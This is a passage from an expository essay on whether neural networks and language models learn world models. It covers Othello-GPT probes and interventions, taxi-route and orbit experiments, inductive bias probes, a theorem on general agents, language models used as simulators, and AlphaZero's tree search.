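Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define a predictor as a learned system that estimates

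p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t).

Here s is the state, a is the agent's action, o is what the agent observes and r is the reward. The same action can have several results, so the system gives each one a probability. If the agent can't see the whole state, it has to estimate the state from what it has observed and done so far.

Engineers have built such systems for years. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation that its own network generated. The Dreamer programs learn a model of a game or a control task and then practise in sequences that the model generates. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts an abstract summary of what a video will show next, and researchers have used it to plan robots' movements. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene that a user can move around in, and developers use it to simulate rare events for driverless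 cars. Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that no AI system has a predictor.

A working predictor may still be unreliable over long stretches. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of predicting 100 steps in a row correctly. It is also a trained network, so it can fail on rare cases for the same reasons as any other network. It may also represent very little of its environment. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in several games without being told the rules, but its model predicts only the quantities it needs for planning.

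Language models have no separate component that serves as a world model. If they have a world model, it is somewhere in the activity of a network trained to do something else, and researchers have to look for it.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, the network behind the result Mitchell called a proof of principle. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions.

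Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the type used in language models on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4 or D3, and the network learned to predict the next one. The researchers gave it no rules and no description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4.

After training, the move the network ranked most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. For a second network, trained on a much smaller set of human championship games, the figure was 5%. To check that the first network hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

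*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a story about a crow to explain the remaining question. Two people play Othello, calling out their moves, and a crow outside the window can hear them but can't see the board. After many games, the crow starts calling out moves that are nearly all legal. It might have learned only superficial habits about which calls follow which, but the players then look outside and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches their board position.

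### Reading the board with a probe

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues recorded its activity after each move and trained probes to predict from this activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty".

These were nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board itself, even if the network had only passed the moves along. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. That probe was wrong about 26% of the time, so the low error rate on the trained network came largely from something that network had computed.

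A linear probe can do much less by itself, because it only computes weighted sums of the network's activity. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those probes had been trained to predict the wrong labels. Linear probes trained to label each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent got up to 99.6% of squares right.

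Some simple algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then

c = m × t,

where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the network stores m and t separately, a linear probe can read m, but no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. Such a probe could still tell which squares are empty and guess the colours of the rest. With 53% of squares empty and half the guesses right, it would score about 76%, which is close to what the linear probes for black and white achieved.

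The network's coding also suits the game better than the one the researchers first thought of, because the rules are the same for both colours and a move is legal if it traps the *opponent's* discs. So a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a piece of information, since the researcher may have probed for the wrong coding of it.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. The crow may have laid out the seeds and then chosen its calls in some other way. A network's activity contains a great deal of information that doesn't affect its output. Training a probe can't separate this from the information that does, because the probe is trained only to match the board, not to predict the moves.

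### Changing a disc inside the network

If the crow does consult its seeds, moving one of them should change its calls. Li and colleagues did the equivalent with the network.

1. They gave the network part of a game and let it compute up to a middle layer.
2. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe read the disc as black.
3. They let the next layer run. Because it partly restored the original disc, they adjusted the activity again there, and so on up to the last layer.
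4. They compared the moves the network now favoured with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

They counted an error for each illegal move among the network's top choices and for each legal move missing from them. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the change. Nanda and colleagues later obtained the same effect more simply, by adding a fixed pattern of activity that stood for "mine", "yours" or "empty". This left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

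Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so none could have appeared in the network's training. The network still averaged only 0.06 errors, responding to the altered boards much as someone who knew the rules would.

This is strong evidence that the network represents the state of the board and uses it, but much weaker evidence that it has a predictor. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the recovered board applies to only one game and lacks the mechanism that generates the moves. Nanda and colleagues did find part of a mechanism. The network also represents which discs the last move flipped, and changing this information altered its choice of moves roughly as expected. But it does not play through the game one move at a time, as a person reconstructing the position would. A game can last 60 moves, and the network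 has only eight layers for sequential steps.

The network also does not always need its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Late in a game, most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal moves, so a cruder method often works. Changing a disc on the internal board still changed the network's choices at this stage, so it seems to use both methods.

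### Many small rules

Researchers have since studied how the network works out the board and uses it to choose a move, and much of what they found consists of rules that cover only a few squares each. In 2024, Lin and colleagues identified a unit that becomes active when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, because a disc on A4 tends to trap the discs beside it. It is wrong if the line has no disc of the right colour at its far end, and other units then have to correct the mistake. The unit's rule works only for these squares, whereas someone who understood Othello would apply the same rule to every line on the board.

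Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such units systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They tried to predict each unit's activity from the answers to at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one later layer, these predictions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. Many of these units responded to a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

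They then switched off the units for one such line and looked at positions where that line made the move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of these positions, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different line made the same move legal. So the units do what their rules describe, but in most positions other parts of the network kept the move's probability from falling that far. Singh and colleagues think the network combines such rules with more distributed processes that their method misses.

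Arithmetic is a similar case. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", many units that each respond when the numbers or the result fit some pattern. To add 47 and 38, for example, one unit might raise the probability of every answer between 80 and 90, and another might do the same for every answer that ends in 5. Only 85 fits both patterns. The network never carries a 1, as a child learns to do. This describes a model that answers at once, but a reasoning model can also write out the steps.

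The evidence on Othello suggests that the network can have both a bag of tricks and a world model. Small rules in the early layers help to produce a representation of the board, and small rules in the later layers use it to choose moves. Interventions on this representation change the moves because the later rules depend on it. Human experts may be similar. Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows at least 50,000 patterns, and masters also know where the pieces are.

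The small rules also affect how the network will do on cases that training did not cover. Only about a thousand different lines of discs can make a move legal in Othello, and each appeared many times in the 20 million training games. Even an impossible board consists of these familiar lines, so a network with a separate rule for each line could handle it. The result on impossible boards is therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases than it first appears. Medicine has far more possible combinations of drugs, diseases and faulty instruments, so a collection of local rules would have many more gaps.

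Tests for faithful generalisation are designed to reveal such gaps, and a network can do well on probes but badly on related tests. For example, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that the network trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board.

### From Othello to language models

In 2021, before Othello-GPT, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves. It predicted legal moves accurately, and its predictions suggested that it was tracking the board, but the researchers didn't look inside the model. Adam Karvonen looked inside another chess network in 2024 and found a representation of the board, as in Othello-GPT.

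These networks had learned only a game, but in 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied Llama 2, a family of general language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of places and historical figures, and found that linear probes could recover roughly where each place was and when each person had lived. The models had learned something like a map and a timeline from text alone. But a map of fixed locations doesn't show how anything changes or what would happen if someone acted, which the doctor in the invented case needed to know about haemoglobin.

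More recent studies have tested whether the Othello result depended on one kind of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. All seven learned to play and developed very similar features for the board. Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy at matching these features to the board without supervision, and consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. These results make it less likely that the original finding was an accident of one network's design. However, all seven models were learning a small game with fixed rules, and the newest dates from 2024.

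*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training a network to predict one token at a time encourages it to form an organised representation of its situation. The researchers trained small networks to find routes through maps with 100 locations, and the networks got about 97% of routes right. They then compared a network's activity at moments when two routes differed at the next step but coincided at the step after. If the network organised its activity by where a route was heading, its activity at these moments should be similar. On a scale where 1 means identical in direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity on random maps was 0.05 with one-step training, barely more than for moments chosen at random. It rose to 0.23 when the network was trained to predict two steps ahead.

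But looking further ahead caused a new problem, which Zhong and colleagues showed with a tiny model that learned only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When they trained it to predict two steps ahead, it learned that both C and D lead to E and began to treat them as interchangeable. This strengthened a connection from A to D, although no route in the training data went that way.

The low similarity shows that a network can be right nearly every time without grouping situations by what they lead to. It doesn't prove that the ordinary network lacked a readable state, since a probe can pick out a small component shared by two patterns that are otherwise mostly different. Like the work on Othello, this study used small networks built for the experiment. Large commercial models differ in size, range of training data and further training with rewards, so neither result necessarily applies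 to them.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Another approach doesn't require looking inside the network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They use "model" to mean a predictor that estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

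The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that the agent can reach every state from every other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and that the probabilities of their results never change.

The other assumptions concern the agent. It receives a goal made up of steps to complete in order. The goal may offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

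Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth for an agent that can handle goals with 51 steps, and within about 0.011 for one that can handle goals with 5,001 steps. An agent that pursues longer goals successfully must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

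The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever turns on a light 30% of the time, and we want to learn this probability by watching the agent. We ask it to pull the lever 100 times and let it choose whether to aim for the light coming on at most r times or more than r times. A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is 10 and "at most r" when r is 60. As we raise r one step at a time, the agent should switch at about 30, which gives us the probability. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. Repeating this for every state and action yields the whole model.

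The observer needs only the agent's choices, which avoids the worry that a probe supplied part of the world model itself. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to it. They still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, and the error shrank as the agent became able to handle longer goals.

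By contrast, an agent that cares only about the next step has to know which action is most likely to work to choose well, but it doesn't have to know how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

The theorem guarantees little about rare events, which matter most to premise 3. Suppose an action has a bad result one time in a thousand. With 51-step goals and a failure rate of 0.1, the formula allows an error of up to 0.0067, almost seven times the probability, so the agent could have learned that the bad result never happens. The agent would have to handle goals with more than 2,200 steps before the formula guaranteed an error no bigger than the probability. Richens and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that is imperfect, or that plans only a limited number of steps ahead, need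 not learn about improbable results.

The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its choices carry enough information to reconstruct one. The paper leaves open whether the agent plans with that model. Similarly, an interviewer could recover the cues that nurses used to spot infections in newborn babies before the nurses could state them. The theorem also applies only to agents that are already good at achieving a wide range of goals, and it can't settle whether a particular language model is one of them.

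*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also carry enough information for an observer to construct a model. But in both versions the agent pursues new goals in an environment it has already learned. Richens and Tom Everitt had shown in 2024 that adapting to a wide range of changes in the environment requires a causal model, and the 2025 paper argues that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Two things can occur together in the same pattern whichever one causes the other, so an agent can plan well without learning which does until something interferes with one of them. In the doctor's patient, for example, the anaesthetic spray had produced a low reading on the clip without the usual cause, which is too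 little oxygen reaching the blood from the lungs.

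## Whether a learned world model carries over to new tasks

Early in the seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet travels along an ellipse. His laws predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but they applied only to orbits and didn't explain why the orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity produced the same ellipses, so an astronomer who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month had little reason to prefer them. But Newton's laws could also be used to calculate the force on a planet and the speed of a falling stone, and they explained the tides.

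A neural network can predict the next item in a sequence almost perfectly and still lack a model that would help it answer other questions about the same domain. Researchers can tell whether it has such a model only by testing it on those questions.

### Directions in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and four colleagues trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and used a map with 4,580 intersections to work out a route for each. They wrote each route as a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction without access to the map. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest in varying traffic, and a third from random routes through the streets.

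All three networks became very good at giving directions. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, meaning that a street led that way. The shortest-route network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from each network's activity more than 90% of the time.

However, a network can predict legal moves even if it has learned little about the game. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because it can go wrong only once a column is full. The researchers therefore devised two tests that look at longer continuations.

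1. Does the network treat the same state alike? Two different routes bring the taxi to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other. The researchers generated 30 continuations that the network accepted after one route and checked whether it accepted them after the other. A single disagreement counted as a failure.
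2. Does the network tell different states apart? Two routes leave the taxi in different states, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. The researchers measured how many of these differences the network recognised, and how many of the differences it drew were real.

When two routes led to the same state, the network trained on shortest routes treated them alike only 10% of the time. It detected 20% of the real differences between states, and only 35% of the distinctions it made were real. The network trained on random routes told different states apart almost perfectly, but it treated routes to the same state alike only half the time.

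The tests are a little unfair to the network trained on shortest routes. Its training data contained no roundabout routes, which partly explains why it rejected continuations that were legal but wasteful. That explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random routes. Its data included all sorts of routes, yet it often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

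The researchers also drew the street map that each network's directions implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when nobody could have followed the network's route without one. The maps included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. To check whether the networks had a good map and just made occasional slips, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the networks' errors. The map they drew from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

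The flaws caused failures when the researchers forced detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance per turn, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so at 1% per turn roughly two thirds of routes would have had no detour, and the network seems to have failed on most of the rest.

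The network trained on random wanderings did far better. It still gave valid routes 97% of the time when each turn had a 50% chance of being replaced, although the map it implied was also impossible. Its training probably included many odd situations like those a detour creates. An incoherent world model can therefore be good enough for a task if the training covered the situations that arise in that task.

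Training data had the same effect in Othello. Researchers had found an internal board in the network trained on random games. When different sequences of moves led to the same board, this network treated them alike 98% of the time, and forced moves hardly affected it. The network trained on championship games usually failed to treat such sequences alike, and it completed only 5% of games legally when each turn had a 10% chance of a forced move.

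The study also tested language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer. But when the researchers gave it two sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements, it treated them alike in only 21% of cases. In the rest, it accepted some further statement after one set and rejected it after the other.

### How a network fills in missing answers

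A few examples always fit more than one rule, so anything that learns from them has to favour some rules over others. The kind of rule a learner tends to favour is its inductive bias. For example, a physicist who sees a few measurements of a planet will consider rules that depend on its mass, position and speed, but not rules that depend on the day of the week.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test for world models, which they call an inductive bias probe. Its simplest version works as follows.

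1. The researchers choose a domain whose states they know, and a network that has learned to predict sequences from it.
2. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. They train a copy of the network a little further, on 100 sequences with their labels.
4. They look at the labels that this copy gives to other sequences.
5. They repeat this with 100 different sets of random labels.

Because the labels are random, there is no right answer for a state that is missing from the examples. But if the network has learned to sort sequences by state, it should give the same label to all sequences that lead to the same state. Two measures capture this:

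R = P(same label | same state)

D = 1 − P(same label | different states).

R measures whether the network respects states, and D whether it distinguishes them.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line. Sequences *a* ("right") and *b* ("right, right, left") both end at position 2, while *c* ("right, right") and *d* ("right, right, right, left") both end at position 3. The experimenter gives the network the labels for *a* and *d*, and the network has to supply the labels for *b* and *c*.

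A network that goes by position gives *b* the same label as *a*, and *c* the same label as *d*. A network that goes by the last move gives *c* the same label as *a*, because both end with "right", and *b* the same label as *d*, because both end with "left". The table shows both networks' answers for the four possible pairs of labels.

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Going by position: *a b c d* | Going by last move: *a b c d* |
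|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

The network that labels sequences by position always labels *a* and *b* alike, and *c* and *d* alike, so R is 1. Its labels for sequences at different positions match half the time, because they are random, so D is 0.5, as it should be.

The network that relies on the last move labels *a* and *b* alike in only two of the four rows, and the same is true of *c* and *d*, so R is 0.5. It always labels *a* and *c* alike, and *b* and *d* alike, although the positions in each pair differ. It labels the other two pairs at different positions alike half the time. Sequences at different positions therefore get the same label 75% of the time, so D is 0.25. A network that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect R of 1 but a D of 0, so the test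 needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that a perfect network gets 1 on both and an uninformative one gets 0.

### Positions on a line and Othello boards

The researchers ran the test on a line like this one with up to five positions. They compared transformers, the type of network used in most language models, with several types that read a sequence one item at a time and update a running memory. With five positions, every network's predicted moves were legal 100% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, while the best of the others scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher when the line had fewer positions.

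A transformer trained on Othello games gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. After further training on labels, it scored 0.70 for treating games with the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing games with different boards. A transformer that had never seen a game of Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same further training. By these measures, learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to group games by their boards.

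Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks grouped games by which moves were legal next. The networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if both allowed exactly the same moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This makes sense because its earlier training had rewarded it only for predicting the next move.

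But in the same paper, transfer looked better when networks were trained to answer real questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves got 96% of these answers right, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch, so the first must have learned something useful about the board. The probe may have missed this because it used only 100 examples and arbitrary labels, which made it an unusually hard test.

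### Planets and the force of gravity

For the comparison with Kepler and Newton, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems. They recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals and trained a transformer to predict the next position. It predicted extremely well, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

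In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe showed that the network did not extrapolate from this state. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

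F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. Next they trained it on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all.

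The training examples contained enough information to find the law. When the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar examples, the same search recovered Newton's formula in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This may overinterpret the formulas, because the search program has to return one even when the predictions follow no simple rule. The results are better evidence that the network lacked Newton's law than that it had other laws.

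### Ellipses from a long memory, forces from a short one

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure with gravity came from how that particular network was set up, rather than from a general weakness of networks that learn by prediction. It identifies three design choices that matter.

The researchers who trained the original network divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word, rather than as a number. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. When they used its internal coordinates to draw a circle, they got a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that can't measure distance accurately can't compute a force that depends on distance. In a simpler experiment with waves, they found that ten times as many bins required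 about fourteen times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues could avoid the bins by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but then small errors built up when it predicted many steps ahead. Each prediction became the input for the next, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins.

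Yet it still did not find Newton's solution. The last choice that mattered was how far back the network could look. By Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on where it is and how fast it is moving, and two successive positions are enough to estimate both. If the time between positions is Δt and M is the mass of the sun, then approximately

r_next = 2 r_now − r_before − GM Δt² r_now / |r_now|³.

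The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Suppose GM is 1, Δt is 0.2, and the planet has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The first two terms alone would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199) and keeps the planet on its circular orbit.

When Liu and colleagues gave the network only two positions, a linear probe of its activity accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force. When they gave it 100 positions, this fell to about 90%, but a probe could now recover the shape of the orbit almost perfectly, including the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. With 100 positions, the network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue the curve.

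The network with the long memory also predicted better. Fitting a curve to many points averages out their errors, while a calculation from two points is sensitive to any error in either. The more accurate predictor thus contained less information about the force that produces the orbits, which is a problem for Sutskever's argument that better prediction pushes a network towards a model of what produces the data.

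The reply shows that a transformer can learn to compute forces, but Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem, with a single planet and a sun whose mass was always the same. They showed that the force could be read from the network, but they did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their two-step network would do better on new tasks. They also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws require two. A scientist studying an unknown domain would not know how far back to let the network look.

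Later work has had partial success without restricting the memory so severely. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the long memory, but had one network measure positions from the star and learn how its own representation of a planet changes from one moment to the next. They then trained it on 25 examples of the force for each orbit. The cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, where 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for this network and 0.34 for an ordinary one. A cosine of 0.54 is still an error of about 57 degrees, and the result comes from one training run of each network.

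### Hiding the steps in between

The training task can also determine whether a network extends a rule to new cases. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and simple rules. In one world, "right" always undoes "left". A network that has seen "left" lead from state 7 to state 31 could infer that "right" leads from 31 back to 7. The researchers left out 5% of the moves, all of which the network could infer this way.

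Networks that saw every state along a path learned the moves in the training data but did no better than chance on moves left out of it. Other networks trained on the same paths saw only the starting state and the actions, and had to predict where the actions led. They got 96% of the missing moves right on average across three kinds of rule, including this one. These networks had to combine the moves themselves, whereas a network that sees every state can learn each move separately.

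The improvement did not extend to everything. Neither kind of training taught the networks that repeating an action a certain number of times leads back to the start. A transformer trained on two-move paths got 95% of the missing moves right when they followed directly from what it had seen, but only 49% when it first had to infer another missing move.

Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect in small language models, which they trained on family relationships from the public database Wikidata, with the people's names changed. The models had to infer people's grandparents. They were hardly ever right after training on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", but got 73% right after training on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". However, neither wording taught them to reverse a relationship, such as inferring that Ines's child is Dana from the fact that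 Dana's parent is Ines.

### From small networks to frontier models

The orbit network had 109 million weights, far fewer than the most capable models of 2026, and had to learn mechanics from positions alone. Frontier models were trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law. Their training text covers falling stones, tides and rockets as well as planets. One law helps to predict all of these, so training should push frontier models to learn it much more strongly than it pushes a network that only has to continue orbits. It is harder to tell whether a frontier model will use the law when the prompt doesn't mention it.

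Vafa and colleagues tried this with three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with a number attached to 10 of them, and asked it to fill in the missing numbers. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers were the size of the gravitational force.

Someone who guesses this needs only one of the numbers to work out the missing one. In the sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the number is 0.0000291. The squared distance from the sun is about 728, and multiplying that by the number gives 0.0212. The planet's last position is (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is about 657, so the missing number is 0.0212/657, or 0.0000323.

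Most of the models' answers were poor, and the formulas that best matched them were simpler than the orbit network's but still wrong. The experiment resembles an expert's situation because the models, like the doctor with the grey-faced patient, were not told which principle applied. But it covered only five solar systems and required each model to write out 450 numbers, so some of the errors may come from keeping track of the numbers. Newer models might also do better.

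*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found a related weakness in frontier models. The models saw a random walk through a set of states and then had to use the layout of those states for a new task. They often failed to describe the layout correctly, and they did better when the researchers gave them more guidance about it. So at least part of the difficulty was in working out the layout rather than reasoning with it.

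These results show that good predictions are weak evidence of a usable world model, whatever the size of the network, but they don't show that frontier models in general lack one. The tests that could determine whether a model has one are hard to run on commercial systems, because outsiders usually can't retrain such a model a hundred times or examine its internal activity.

### Language models as simulators

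Researchers can also use a language model as a predictor, the kind of world model LeCun wants, by asking it directly what an action will lead to. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five text-only environments: a household, science experiments, an adventure game, an online shop and a collection of software tools. The model reads what has happened so far and the next action, such as opening a drawer, and has to predict the environment's reply.

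Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the exact reply 65% of the time in the household and 57% in the science experiments. With three examples, it reached 77% and 73%. Some of its errors were probably correct predictions in different words, which counted as wrong. Li and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tens of thousands of recorded sessions in each environment. It predicted about 99% of replies exactly in both the household and the science experiments, 79% in the shop and 49% for the software tools.

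A simulator also has to stay accurate over many steps. The researchers had AI agents carry out tasks inside the simulated environment and then repeated the same actions in the real one. They divided the success rate of the repeated actions by the agents' normal success rate in the real environment, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates were equal. The average ratio was 0.96 in the household, 0.91 in the science experiments and 0.67 in the shop. No model can predict which products a real shop will list in reply to a search. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

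The simulated household still worked well when the researchers changed the layout or introduced new types of room. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the details of particular houses. But the model received a full description of each house at the start, so it only had to predict the effects of actions, and opening a drawer has much the same effect in any room.

The simulator was trained only on sessions from one agent, GPT-4o, and did worse when agents behaved in ways it had not seen. A weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, took more actions that made no sense for the task, and its ratio was often below 0.7. In one comparison on the science experiments, Li and colleagues replaced some of the GPT-4o sessions with sessions from three other agents, keeping the total the same. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81, although it had supplied none of the sessions, but the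 ratio for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

An agent can use such a simulator to check an action before taking it. In the online shop, a purchase ends the task and the agent can't undo it. When GPT-4o could first try out a purchase up to ten times in the simulated shop, its success rate rose from 29% to 35%. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a single model both to act and to predict the results of actions. It reports that training in prediction alone improved the model's scores by 9.0 to 11.3 on kinds of task that were absent from that training. So far, this result comes only from the developers' own tests. If others can reproduce it, it will be some of the best evidence that a language model can learn to predict in one setting and benefit in another.

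## Search, step-by-step reasoning and other forms of machine deliberation

The networks that learned taxi routes and planetary orbits made each prediction in a single pass, much as an expert judges a case at a glance. Other AI systems first search through possible futures, write out intermediate steps, or write and run a program. Premise 4 is false if any of these methods does what an expert's on-demand model does. That depends on whether the system has a model of how the situation can change, builds it for the case at hand, and can tell when a case needs one.

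### AlphaZero's tree search

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network immediately produces the program's equivalent of a master's first impression. It gives each move a probability, which estimates how promising the move is, and gives the position a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), which estimates how the game will end.

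The search then tests this impression by playing out possible continuations. It repeats the following steps, typically hundreds of times for each move.

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program picks a move, then a reply, and so on, until it reaches a position it has not examined before.
2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The program adds the value to the running average of every move that led there, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other.

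In step 1, the program picks the move with the highest score. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the score in a simple form:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is the probability the network initially gave it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant. A move scores well if its average value is high, or if the network gave it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.

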